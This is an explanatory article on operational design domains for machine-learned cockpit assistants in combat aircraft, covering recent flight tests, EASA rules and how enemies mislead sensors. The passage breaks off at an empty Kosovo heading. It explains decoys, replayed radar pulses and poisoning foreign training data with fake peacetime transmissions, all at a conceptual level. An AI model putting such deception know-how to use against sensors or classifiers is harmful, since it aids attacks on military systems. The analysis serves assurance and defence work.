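# Operational design domains for combat cockpit AI under enemy deception

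## Cockpit AI, learned models and deception in air combat

Cockpit AI is software that supports the crew of a combat aircraft, or takes over part of their work, using models trained on data rather than rules written by engineers. Civil aviation regulators plan to approve machine-learned functions only inside an operational design domain, a written set of conditions under which the function may work. This approach is harder to apply in air combat, because an enemy has every reason to create conditions that fall outside the domain or only appear to fall within it. British bombers dropped strips of foil to swamp German radars in 1943, and air forces have spent heavily on deceiving sensors and detecting such deception ever since.

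### What a cockpit assistant does

A modern fighter carries a radar, a receiver that detects other radars, infrared sensors and data links to friendly aircraft. A cockpit assistant fuses their data, combining it into one picture in which a radar track and an infrared track of the same aircraft appear as one object. It identifies the threats in that picture and proposes an action, such as a change of route, but the crew decides what to do.

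The French defence procurement agency, the DGA, has funded work on such assistants since March 2018, when it contracted the planemaker Dassault Aviation and the electronics group Thales for a study programme called Man Machine Teaming. According to Dassault Aviation's *Human-machine interface*, the programme's topics include a virtual assistant and smart cockpit, mission management and intelligent sensors, and 38 projects had started or received notice by November 2019.

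AI that flies the aircraft differs from an assistant because its output moves the control surfaces and the throttle. Dassault Aviation expects AI to free humans from "flying the aircraft" but expects humans to keep "conducting the mission". If an enemy deceives a flying agent, the agent's error changes the aircraft's path at once, whereas the pilot has a chance to catch an assistant's error first. That protection may be limited, because nobody in a cockpit can inspect thousands of radar pulses a second, and a pilot who doubts the assistant's reading of them may have little to check it against.

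### Flight tests in 2025 and 2026

Most of the combat AI that has been publicly demonstrated in flight controls the aircraft. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, take control of a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. Helsing (2025) dates the flights to 28 May and 3 June and notes that a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Centaur manoeuvred in beyond-visual-range combat, where opponents fight on sensor data without seeing each other, and cued the pilot to fire. Saab (2025) counts three flights, the last against a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and also switched off the command-and-control data. This was a fair test of how the agent handles missing information, but not of how it handles false information. Neither company mentions decoys, jamming or any other deception.

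In April 2026 the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School flew the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt as a flying testbed, against a T-38 jet trainer. An infrared pod under the X-62A tracked the trainer, and an AI agent used the track to steer into an intercept position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The live sensor was a real advance. In an earlier mock dogfight between the X-62A and a crewed F-16, the two aircraft exchanged data throughout, which made it much easier for the agent to find its opponent, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. TWZ adds that infrared sensors are immune to radio jamming, but flares are designed to mislead infrared seekers. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*,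 mentions any attempt to mislead the X-62A's sensor. Kohler's account also covers parallel tests of safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft inside limits set by its users.

Standard F-16s followed in the summer under VENOM, a programme in which the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fitted the jets with a kit that lets an AI agent fly them. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* dates the check flights to June 2026 and the first flights under an agent's control to July, with a pilot on board to monitor. The pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). DARPA does not mention deception either, though its programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, concedes that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in the "extreme fog and friction" of war.

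The test closest to a cockpit assistant also has the least public detail. On 22 September 2026, Dassault Aviation (2026) announced that it had flown two AI algorithms on the Rafale fighter, one from its own engineers and one developed with cortAIx, the AI arm of Thales. The company presents them as part of an effort to bring "controlled and supervised AI" into the cockpit to support the crew, and considers them mature enough for future Rafale upgrades. *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* (Satam, 2026) points out that the company disclosed neither the algorithms' functions nor the test configuration. The two companies' wider agreement, described in *Dassault Aviation and cortAIx sign a strategic partnership for a sovereign AI* (Dassault Aviation and Thales, 2025), covers observation, situation analysis, decision-making, planning and control, so the algorithms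 could serve almost any step between collecting sensor data and advising the crew. Dassault names the availability and quality of operational data, "real or simulated", as a challenge specific to military aviation, but does not mention deception.

Somebody may well have flown these agents against decoys without reporting it publicly. Companies write press releases to advertise success, and air forces keep secret how their sensors perform against countermeasures. Lockheed Martin describes the infrared data in its test as classified. Still, an outsider cannot cite any of the four tests as evidence that a learned function still works when an enemy tries to deceive it.

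Upgrades to existing fighters look like the earliest way to bring cockpit AI into service. *Dassault's summer pivot* (Barone, 2026) reports plans for autonomy functions in the Rafale's F5 standard, which should enter service between 2033 and 2035. Among the new aircraft programmes, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) lost its joint fighter in June 2026, according to *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026), but work continues on its combat cloud, a network to connect aircraft and drones. The United Kingdom, Italy and Japan are pursuing the rival Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). Germany is considering joining it, with a decision on its course due in early 2027, according to *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* (UA.News).

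### Emitters, threat libraries and the means of deception

An emitter is any source of radio energy that sensors can pick up. Of these, fighter pilots worry most about enemy radars, because a radar may be guiding a missile.

A pulsed radar sends out a short burst of radio energy and listens for the echo. Radio waves cover about 300 metres in a microsecond, and the echo has to travel out and back, so each microsecond of delay stands for 150 metres of distance. Four quantities describe the pulses well enough for most purposes:

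- The carrier frequency is the frequency of the radio wave inside the burst.
- The pulse interval is the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next.
- The pulse width is the length of the burst.
- The scan pattern is the way the beam sweeps the sky, which a distant receiver registers as a regular rise and fall in signal strength.

These quantities depend on the radar's purpose. In the simplest design, the radar must wait for the farthest echo before it sends the next pulse, so a pulse interval *T* limits its range to *R* = *cT*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An interval of 2,000 microseconds allows a range of 300 kilometres, which suits a search radar, while 400 microseconds allows 60 kilometres. The scan pattern is also informative, since a beam that stops sweeping and stays on one aircraft usually means that the radar is tracking it, perhaps for a missile. An aircraft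 can gather all this without transmitting, and it can often detect a radar from farther away than the radar can detect it, because the pulse travels only one way to reach the aircraft, while the echo must also travel back.

To identify an emitter, the aircraft compares its measurements of the signal with a threat library, which stores the values that each known emitter uses. Dassault Aviation's *NAMIB, the New Electronic Warfare Payload Successfully Completes a Collaborative Flight* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Rafale flew with an uncrewed aircraft carrying a device that detects, identifies and locates emitters.

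A library entry exists only if someone has recorded the emitter or obtained its specifications another way. Militaries know that others record their signals, so radar crews keep some modes for wartime. These war reserve modes use frequencies, pulse intervals or scan patterns that crews avoid transmitting in peacetime where a foreign receiver could pick them up. When a war starts, such a mode may match nothing in the enemy's library, even if the radar has stood in the same place for years.

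Jamming is cruder. The jammer transmits strong noise on the frequencies a sensor uses, which drowns out the real signal. The victim generally notices, because a screen full of noise looks different from an empty sky.

A decoy presents a false target to sensors. It can be an object that reflects or radiates like a more valuable one, such as a flare or a small drone with a radar echo as large as an airliner's. It can also be a cheap ground transmitter that emits the pulses of a missile radar while the real battery's radar stays off elsewhere.

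The most refined trick is to create false targets by replaying a radar's own pulses. A device on the aircraft being observed records each incoming pulse digitally and transmits a copy after a short delay. A 10-microsecond delay makes a second aircraft appear on the radar 1.5 kilometres behind the real one, and a small shift in frequency gives it a false speed. The radar's signal processing is built to pick out the shape of its own pulses, so the copy passes for a real echo, whereas noise would not.

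Replay works against a radar because the radar transmits a signal the enemy can copy. A passive receiver transmits nothing, but an enemy can still fool it with a transmitter that imitates a known emitter. All these methods give a learned model inputs that are unfamiliar, counterfeit or, where the enemy can study the model, designed to make it err.

### Training data, distribution and generalisation

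A learned model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. To build one that identifies radars, developers gather training data, which consists of examples of measured pulses labeled with the name of the emitter that sent them. A program then adjusts the numbers in small steps to bring the formula's answers closer to the right names, without anyone writing a rule for a particular radar.

The distribution of the examples is which signals occur and how often. Signals recorded on peacetime patrols have a different distribution from the signals of a war. Generalisation means giving right answers on inputs that were not in the training data. Without it, a model would be no better than a list of its training examples. Developers measure generalisation by testing the finished model on examples they kept out of training. If the model gets 200 of 10,000 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its true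 error rate is about 1.7% to 2.3%.

That range is narrow, but it applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test examples. A change in the mix of inputs alone can make it invalid. For example, a model might identify a common radar correctly 99% of the time and a rare one only 60% of the time (illustrative figures). If the rare radar accounts for one signal in a hundred, the model is right 98.6% of the time overall. If the enemy switches on enough of the rare radars to produce half the signals, accuracy drops to 79.5%, even though the model and the individual signals are the same. In civil flying the mix drifts with weather and traffic, but an enemy can change it deliberately to exploit the model's weaknesses.

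Combat recordings are scarce, so developers rely on simulation. Helsing trains Centaur by reinforcement learning with self-play, in which an agent fights simulated versions of itself and training adjusts its parameters to favour whatever wins. The company claims that Centaur gains decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours. The American programme began simulated fights in 2024, first one against one and later two against two, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. Simulation can evidently provide enough combat experience, but only with the sensor effects that somebody has programmed into it. An agent may discover tactics in simulation that no human thought of, yet never encounter a replayed radar pulse if the simulated radar cannot receive one.

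### An invented assistant

A hypothetical assistant handles only radars. It receives the four quantities, identifies the emitter and advises the pilot on a route. Its training data cover three emitters, and all numbers here are illustrative.

| Emitter (illustrative) | Carrier frequency | Pulse interval | Pulse width | Scan pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A, long-range search | 3.0–3.2 GHz | 2,000–2,500 µs | 10–20 µs | full turn every 10 s |
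| Radar B, missile guidance | 9.2–9.6 GHz | 400–500 µs | 0.5–1.0 µs | beam stays on the aircraft |
| Radar C, ship navigation | 9.3–9.5 GHz | 600–1,200 µs | 0.1–1.0 µs | full turn every 2–3 s |

The aircraft's receiver first sorts the mixed pulses from several radars into one train per emitter. Suppose one train has a carrier frequency of 9.4 GHz, a pulse interval of 450 microseconds, a pulse width of 0.8 microseconds and a steady beam. The frequency and width fit both Radar B and Radar C, but the interval and steady beam fit B better, and the model gives B a score of 0.97 out of 1. Radar B's missiles reach 40 kilometres and the emitter is 60 kilometres ahead, so the assistant advises a turn that keeps the aircraft at least 50 kilometres away and adds six minutes to the flight. The pilot can accept or refuse this advice.

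A lookup table would be enough for three rows this simple, but real signals are harder to match. Pulses go missing, many radars change frequency or interval from one pulse to the next, and the entries in a full library overlap far more than these do. A model trained on recordings can weigh all four quantities together where a table would return several matches or none. However, "no match" is sometimes the correct answer. A common kind of classifier divides a total score of 1 among the emitters in its training data, so it will assign one of those names to any signal, even one from a radar that nobody has ever recorded.

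If the assistant mistakes Radar B for a ship's navigation radar, the aircraft flies on into missile range. If it mistakes a transmitter on a truck for Radar B, the aircraft loses six minutes and some fuel, and the enemy has influenced its route.

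## What an operational design domain is in civil learning assurance

A regulator who approves a learned function, such as the hypothetical radar assistant, has to know the conditions under which its test results apply. The operational design domain (ODD), or domain for short, is meant to specify those conditions.

The term comes from road vehicles. SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels, uses it for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. A system designed for dry motorways need not cope with a snowy village street, provided it never drives on one by itself. This reduces the range of conditions engineers must design for, but safety then also depends on whatever prevents the system from driving outside them.

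The car industry develops its domains around scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that aviation cannot simply adopt the car industry's guidance. Regulators treat the two industries differently, aviation demands stricter assurance, and a new method has to fit the safety assessments aircraft makers already carry out. They therefore build the domain from measurable quantities and the data a model may receive in operation.

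### EASA's two domains

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, oversees the safety of civil aviation in the European Union and has no authority over military aircraft. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, separates two sets of conditions:

- The operational domain (OD) belongs to the whole AI-based system. It contains the conditions in which the system should function as intended.
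- The ODD belongs to the "AI/ML constituent", which is the model together with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. It refines the conditions of the OD.

Aircraft makers have long recorded operating conditions, but less formally than a learned component requires, so EASA formalised the practice as the operational design domain (ODD). It did so because a description of the whole system is too coarse for choosing data. For example, "flies at up to 15 kilometres in any weather" may help airframe designers, but it doesn't help someone decide which pulse intervals a radar classifier should learn from.

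Both domains support learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned activities that justify confidence in a component built from data. Engineers can trace the code of ordinary flight software back to written requirements, but they cannot do this with a trained model, because none of its adjustable numbers corresponds to a requirement. EASA therefore wants evidence about the data, the training and the tests. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, generalises to unseen inputs and remains robust.

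Under the concept paper, applicants define the OD when they characterise the application, and they define the ODD as part of learning assurance. The domains then set requirements for the data used in training, model implementation and flight. EASA calls a "correct and complete" ODD a prerequisite for data sets of adequate quality. Engineers can check correctness by comparing each written limit with flight records or manuals. Completeness is much harder to show, because a condition that nobody thought of won't appear in the document.

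The rest of EASA's requirements depend on how much authority the AI has and how much harm a failure could do. At Level 1, the AI assists a human who makes every decision and carries out every action. The invented assistant would be at this level. A Level 2 system can select and carry out actions under the user's full oversight, and a Level 3 system has full authority. Aviation also grades components by development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will not at first accept models trained on labelled examples in components at level A or B. It will accept models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D.

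### Where the rules stand

The concept paper is only guidance, and EASA does not consider it definitive or detailed. EASA issued the first proposal in its formal rulemaking, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives the proposal's full title, which refers to detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness with "acceptable means of compliance", methods that the regulator announces in advance it will accept. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act and hopes to extend the framework to other branches of aviation later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems built from data and includes guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics.

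The main change is in legal standing. Until now, EASA could use the concept paper in an individual certification project, but applicants had no common specification to follow. The proposal still includes the operational domain. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists it among the proposal's main subjects.

None of this is in force yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses in September. EASA had also not yet published the second proposal, which it had planned for 2026. In the meantime, EASA (2026) has advised Asian and Pacific aviation authorities to ask applicants early about the boundaries of the intended domain and what the system should not be used for.

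EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. Centaur, the agent that flew the Gripen E, learned by reinforcement learning and controls the aircraft, so civil guidance has only begun to address agents of its kind. The invented assistant learns from labelled pulses and only advises, so it fits the older and better developed part of the guidance.

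Alongside the regulator, industry is writing a standard for developing and assuring learned components. It has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983, because a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, is drafting it. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for a meeting with the American regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

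The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to assurance level C. An AI adviser whose mistake could take a fighter into missile range might well rate higher. The draft also leaves out information security, which the committee plans to treat in a separate report. This is a serious gap for military readers because deliberate interference with a model's inputs is at least partly a security problem.

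### From the flight envelope to the model

Fateh Kaakai, who co-chairs the European half of the committee, and his co-authors offer their method as one of the cornerstones of the standard. They describe a domain by listing parameters, the range of values each may take and, where relevant, how often the values occur. They sort the parameters into three groups:

- Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature, wind or, for a camera, brightness and contrast. For the invented assistant, this group would include the carrier frequencies and pulse intervals of the radars in the area.
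- Operational parameters describe what the aircraft is doing, such as its altitude, speed and roll angle. A steep bank, for instance, can turn one of the assistant's antennas away from the radar.
- System health parameters specify which failures and how much wear the function must tolerate. The assistant's developers would have to decide whether it should still work with a broken antenna.

The ranges together form a box with one dimension per parameter. The domain often fills only part of this box, because some combinations of values never occur or are unsafe.

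Engineers then allocate the OD downwards, which means that each layer of the design receives the portion in which it has to work. Kaakai and colleagues demonstrate this with take-off and only two parameters, altitude and Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's airspeed to the speed of sound:

1. The OD of the aircraft is its flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number at which it may fly.
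2. A subsystem that uses machine learning during take-off receives the low and slow part of the envelope.
3. The constituent inside this subsystem receives Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The negative figure allows for airfields below sea level.
4. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train a model on, so the model's own domain starts at 0 feet. Its Mach range stays the same.

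A take-off at Mach 0.3 and −500 feet is now inside the constituent's domain but outside the model's. The conventional software around the model has to detect this case and pass it to another function. The aircraft may fly there safely, but the model has no basis for an answer. A model's domain may also extend beyond the range in which the aircraft will use it, because a margin makes the model more robust.

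The upper limit of Mach 0.4 causes a different problem, because heavy aircraft such as freighters often exceed it during take-off. If the designers meant to exclude freighters, the limit is correct and the operator must respect it. If they forgot freighters, a requirement is missing, and nobody notices until a freighter takes off at Mach 0.45. The domain in actual use then extends to Mach 0.5, although the documented limit is still 0.4. The flight is normal, and the input falls outside the domain only because the document is wrong.

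### Six categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues sort the data that a model can receive into six categories. The examples below use the same model, whose domain is Mach 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits at once | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
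| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a processing error | 20,000 ft entered as 2,000 ft, at Mach 0.35 |
| Novelty | Inside every written range, but belongs outside | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Some corner cases cannot occur. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, for example, would require an aircraft to be standing on a runway at that height, and no such runway exists. In the paper, these infeasible corners count as outliers, so the domain is a box with a piece cut off. The categories also depend on the layer. Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for the model but nominal data for the constituent, whose domain extends below sea level.

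Engineers sort the data to decide how to handle each category. The model has to give correct answers on nominal data, edge cases and feasible corner cases, including those missing from its training data. Outliers should never reach the model, so the surrounding system filters them out or sends them to a different function. Developers also analyse outliers found in service, because some, like the freighter's take-off, should have been inside the domain. An inlier looks valid despite the error, so the best protection is a second, dissimilar source, such as another altimeter, whose reading would differ.

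### What "novelty" means here

Kaakai and his co-authors use "novelty" for data that look normal but belong outside the domain. Each written parameter is within its range, but the data would be outside the domain if the engineers had included at least one more parameter. Machine-learning engineers often use "novelty detection" differently, to mean finding inputs that look unlike the training data.

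The missing parameter in their example is air temperature. The model learned from take-offs in cooler air and receives only Mach number and altitude. Sound travels faster in warmer air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the right response to a given Mach number and altitude changes. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, both inputs are within their ranges, but the model gives the response appropriate for Mach 0.225.

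The size of that error is exaggerated. At 14,000 feet, air 30 °C warmer than standard lowers the Mach number at a given airspeed by only about 5%, from 0.30 to about 0.284. But the mechanism is sound, and warm air would also impair a real take-off function in other ways, because it is thinner and gives less lift.

Something similar could happen to the invented assistant without any enemy. Air forces run training ranges with transmitters that imitate hostile radars, and one of these might send exactly the same pulses as Radar B. All four quantities would be within the written ranges, and the assistant would advise a detour around missiles that do not exist. The developers would have left out a parameter, perhaps the aircraft's position relative to known training ranges.

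Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in operation may not detect novelty data. They reason that if a monitor could detect such data, the feature that distinguishes them would already be among the domain's parameters, and the data would be nominal rather than novelty. By their own definition, "outlier" would usually be a better word than "nominal", but in either case a monitor that checks the written parameters cannot detect that a parameter is missing.

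This argument is nearly true by definition, so it is hard to refute but limited in scope. It applies fully to a monitor that compares live values with written limits. A monitor that examines the raw signal or the model's internal calculations might detect a difference that nobody had named, and the paper's wording, "may not be detectable", allows for this. The paper also suggests that the system could catch the consequences by discarding any answer outside a plausible range and switching to another function. That would help if the take-off model gave an absurd control value, but it would not help with the assistant, because "Radar B" is a plausible answer.

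The remaining defence is to identify the parameters thoroughly during design and to revise the domain when testing or service reveals a gap. Neither the paper nor the standards of its time contained a rigorous process for this. The paper left developing and validating domains, and verifying that tests cover them, to later work. It relied largely on agreement within the committee as validation of the categories themselves.

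### Two ways of writing a domain

EASA's concept paper sets objectives but leaves the choice of tools and processes to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes a sequence of documents to fill this gap. Developers begin with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for what and in what circumstances. They then define the OD and break the system's task down into functions. From these three documents they derive the ODD of the learned constituent. An earlier DLR paper, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), had already treated the concept of operations, the OD and the ODD as central to learning assurance.

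Applied to the invented assistant, the concept of operations might be a single pilot who crosses hostile territory and wants early warning of radars. The task divides into receiving pulses, sorting them into trains, identifying the emitter and planning a route. Only identification uses a learned model. The developers then translate each condition in the OD into something this model can encounter:

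| Condition in the OD (illustrative) | Condition in the ODD (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Radars at distances of 20 to 300 km | Signal 10 to 40 decibels above the noise |
| Up to 20 radars transmitting at once | Up to 30% of the pulses missing from a train |
| Bank angles of up to 60° | Gaps of up to 2 seconds in the signal |
| Radars A, B and C | The ranges of frequency, interval, width and scan pattern for each radar |

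Deriving the ODD from the concept of operations lets a reviewer trace every line of it back to a reason. The ODD can also include conditions for which nobody has data yet, so the developers know what data to collect. But this approach depends on foresight. If the concept of operations does not mention training ranges, no later step will add them.

The opposite method computes the domain from recordings. In the simplest version, a program takes the smallest and largest recorded values of each parameter. For Radars B and C together, this gives pulse intervals from 400 to 1,200 microseconds. This range includes 550 microseconds, which neither radar uses, because B stops at 500 and C starts at 600.

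A kernel method can leave such gaps out. It places a small bump of width *h* on each of the *n* recorded values *xᵢ* and averages them:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ exp(−(*x* − *xᵢ*)² / 2*h*²)

The domain then consists of all values *x* for which *f*(*x*) exceeds a chosen threshold. An interval of 550 microseconds is 50 microseconds from the nearest recording on either side. If *h* is 10 microseconds, each of these recordings contributes e^(−12.5), or about 0.000004, of its full height, and 550 lies outside the domain. If *h* is 50 microseconds, each contributes e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, and 550 probably lies inside. With several parameters, the same calculation also accounts for which values occur together, such as short intervals that occur only with a steady beam.

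A computed domain describes the available data more faithfully than a table written by a person could. However, somebody must still choose *h* and the threshold, and those choices are harder to justify to a certification authority than a range such as "Radar B uses 400 to 500 microseconds". The data will also always appear to cover the domain well, because the domain was computed from that data. If the recordings are from peacetime patrols, the computed domain will describe only peacetime patrols.

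Both methods can still miss a parameter, either because the writers did not consider it or because the recorder did not store it. Developers can benefit from using both and comparing the results. Where the written domain extends beyond the computed one, they lack data and must either collect more or shrink the domain, as in the example of take-off below sea level. Where recordings fall outside the written domain, its writers have probably overlooked a condition.

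### Three jobs for one document

A domain governs data collection, test coverage and monitoring. For data collection, it specifies which examples the assistant's developers need. These must cover all three radars, with strong and weak signals and with complete and broken pulse trains. The developers also need them in suitable proportions, because a model trained on 99% clear signals can do well in training without learning to handle the others.

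Test coverage requires a lot of data. Suppose the developers divide the range of each of the assistant's four quantities into ten parts, treating the scan pattern as a number for simplicity. That makes 10,000 cells. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate in one cell is below 1%, they need about 300 test examples from that cell with no errors, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Making the same claim for every cell would take three million examples. Adding a fifth parameter to avoid the kind of novelty that Kaakai et al. describe would raise this to 30 million.

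Developers do not have to test every cell equally, because many are empty and others are so similar that one test can stand for several. Some automotive engineers divide a domain into small parts, which they call micro-ODDs, and tie each to its own validation tests. But a more complete description of the domain is still harder to cover, because each parameter added to close a gap spreads the same data more thinly, and combat data are already scarce.

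In flight, a run-time monitor, a separate function that checks whether the model is inside its domain, can compare each live value with the domain's written limits. It can do so only for parameters that the aircraft measures or can calculate. The aircraft tracks its own position, so a monitor could check whether a training range is nearby. The developers could also write into the domain that a Radar B signal must come from a real missile battery, but a monitor could not check this because the receiver measures only pulses.

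## Unfamiliar, counterfeit and adversarial inputs

A transmitter that copies Radar B's pulses stays within every written limit of the invented assistant's domain, while a radar that nobody has recorded may break several. The unrecorded radar is an out-of-distribution input, which means it is unlike the data used to train and test the model. Engineers often use the same term for the copy, but it doesn't fit, because the enemy built the copy to look like the training data.

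An enemy can do at least four different things to a learned function:

- An unfamiliar input is unlike anything in the training data. A war reserve mode is one example.
- A counterfeit input looks ordinary but means something else. Decoys and replayed pulses produce such inputs, and so does a false satellite-navigation signal.
- An adversarial input comes from a search. Somebody looks for an input, or a small change to one, that makes a particular model err.
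- An unfamiliar tactic combines ordinary events in a way the developers did not expect. One missile battery might transmit openly so that aircraft turn away, for instance, while another waits in silence beside the new route.

| Enemy action | Inside the written domain? | Does the model err? | Does the input alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Usually not, but wide limits can let it in | Usually, because the right answer may not be among its options | Often, if somebody measures the right feature |
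| Counterfeit input | Yes | Its answer fits the signal but not the object | No, if the copy is good enough |
| Adversarial input | Usually | Yes, by design | Sometimes, through small statistical traces |
| Unfamiliar tactic | Yes, event by event | Not necessarily, since every identification can be right while the advice is harmful | No single input does, though the sequence may |

Counterfeits are the easiest inputs to overlook because people expect deception to look strange. Enemies design good decoys to look in-distribution. As a decoy improves, its signal moves closer to the middle of the training data, the model's score tends to rise, and a monitor for unusual inputs has less to detect. The result resembles the "novelty" category of Kaakai and colleagues, except that the enemy causes it deliberately.

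### Unfamiliar inputs and misplaced confidence

Suppose the enemy switches on a fourth radar that nobody has recorded, with a frequency of 5.6 GHz and a pulse interval of 250 microseconds (illustrative). Both values are outside the assistant's written ranges, so a monitor that compares values with limits would flag them. The classifier has no such check. Many classifiers calculate a number *zᵢ* for each known emitter and turn these numbers into scores:

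*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*)

If the new signal yields 1 for Radar A, 2 for Radar B and 6 for Radar C, then C's score is 403 / (3 + 7 + 403), or about 0.98. The system would report to the pilot, with 98% confidence, that a ship's navigation radar lies ahead. Subtracting 5 from all three numbers would leave the scores unchanged. A score therefore shows how much better one known radar fits the signal than the others do, and it can be high even when none fits well.

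The best-known military case of such confidence is an experimental target recogniser that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior U.S. Air Force intelligence officer, discussed in public in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One story carried in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest that December (2021), describes the test. The program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in one sensor's oblique views, then several missiles in data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down. Simpson put its accuracy on the second sensor's data at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was 90%. By his estimate, it got seven or eight answers in ten wrong, when its confidence implied about one.

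These figures come from Simpson's spoken remarks. The story doesn't give the number of test images or explain how the program calculated its confidence. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described only a change of sensor, angle and number of missiles. No enemy took part, and he blamed the training data. The case is good evidence that a recogniser can fail badly without its confidence falling, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens or how well an enemy could cause it.

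A smaller drop can come from changes that nobody notices. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), by Browne, Harp and two other U.S. Air Force officers, cites a breast-cancer detector whose accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when researchers moved it to another hospital. The researchers had kept every factor they anticipated the same, but the new hospital had different lighting, patients and photographic procedures. The officers, who argue against relying on autonomous combat aircraft in the near term, also recount how U.S. Marines defeated a DARPA surveillance system by walking around in a cardboard box, holding branches to look like trees, or doing somersaults.

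A written domain can help with some of these failures more than others. A domain could have excluded the second sensor's data in Simpson's test, because "oblique views only" is easy to write and an aircraft can usually calculate its viewing angle. Hospital lighting is just as easy to write down, but only after somebody has realised that it matters, and developers are unlikely to think of listing somersaults.

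Developers also cannot rely on the model to detect unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the U.S. Air Force, concludes that AI models cannot robustly detect when data are out-of-distribution. It also warns that camouflage, concealment and deception can deny or poison training data. Radar crews deny data when they save a mode for wartime. They could also poison it by transmitting in peacetime a pattern they never intend to use in war, so that foreign developers train their models on the wrong pulses.

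### The decoy error floor

More and better training data can help the system recognize signals that were previously unfamiliar, but it cannot help the system tell a decoy from the real object if both produce the same measurements.

Suppose the assistant's receiver picks up 100 emitters with Radar B's signature, of which 70 are missile batteries and 30 are decoys (illustrative). All four measured quantities are the same for both groups. A classifier that always answers "battery" is wrong about the 30 decoys, and one that always answers "decoy" is wrong about the 70 batteries. It could also mix its answers at random. If it answers "battery" with probability *q*, its expected error rate is

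0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*) = 0.7 − 0.4*q*

This is lowest at *q* = 1, where it equals 0.3. Any classifier that uses only these features therefore has an expected error rate of at least 30% on these tracks. In general, if a share *d* of the tracks are decoys, the minimum expected error rate is the smaller of *d* and 1 − *d*. A larger network, longer training or a different algorithm would not lower it.

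The classifier can still report its uncertainty. If its training data contained the same mix of batteries and decoys, it could learn to give such signals a score of 0.7 for "battery", and the pilot could read that as a 70% chance of a real battery. But the enemy decides how many decoys to switch on. A model trained on 2% decoys would learn to give a score of 0.98, and would still give that score after the enemy raised the share to 30%, because the individual signals would be the same.

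Knowing the true share may not help the pilot much either. Suppose, for illustration, that flying into missile range is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary detour. The pilot should then turn away whenever the probability of a real battery exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If 97 of every 100 such signals came from decoys, that probability would be 3%, and the pilot should still detour. An enemy with cheap transmitters can therefore influence a pilot's route without deceiving the pilot.

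Lowering the error floor requires measuring something else. Suppose an infrared sensor detects a hot generator at 90% of the real batteries but only 20% of the decoys. Of the 100 emitters, 63 batteries and 6 decoys are then hot, while 7 batteries and 24 decoys are cold. A classifier that labels hot emitters as batteries and cold ones as decoys makes 6 + 7 = 13 errors instead of 30. If the enemy puts a heater beside every decoy, most of that gain disappears, although each decoy then costs more to build and run.

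### Decoys in Kosovo, 1999

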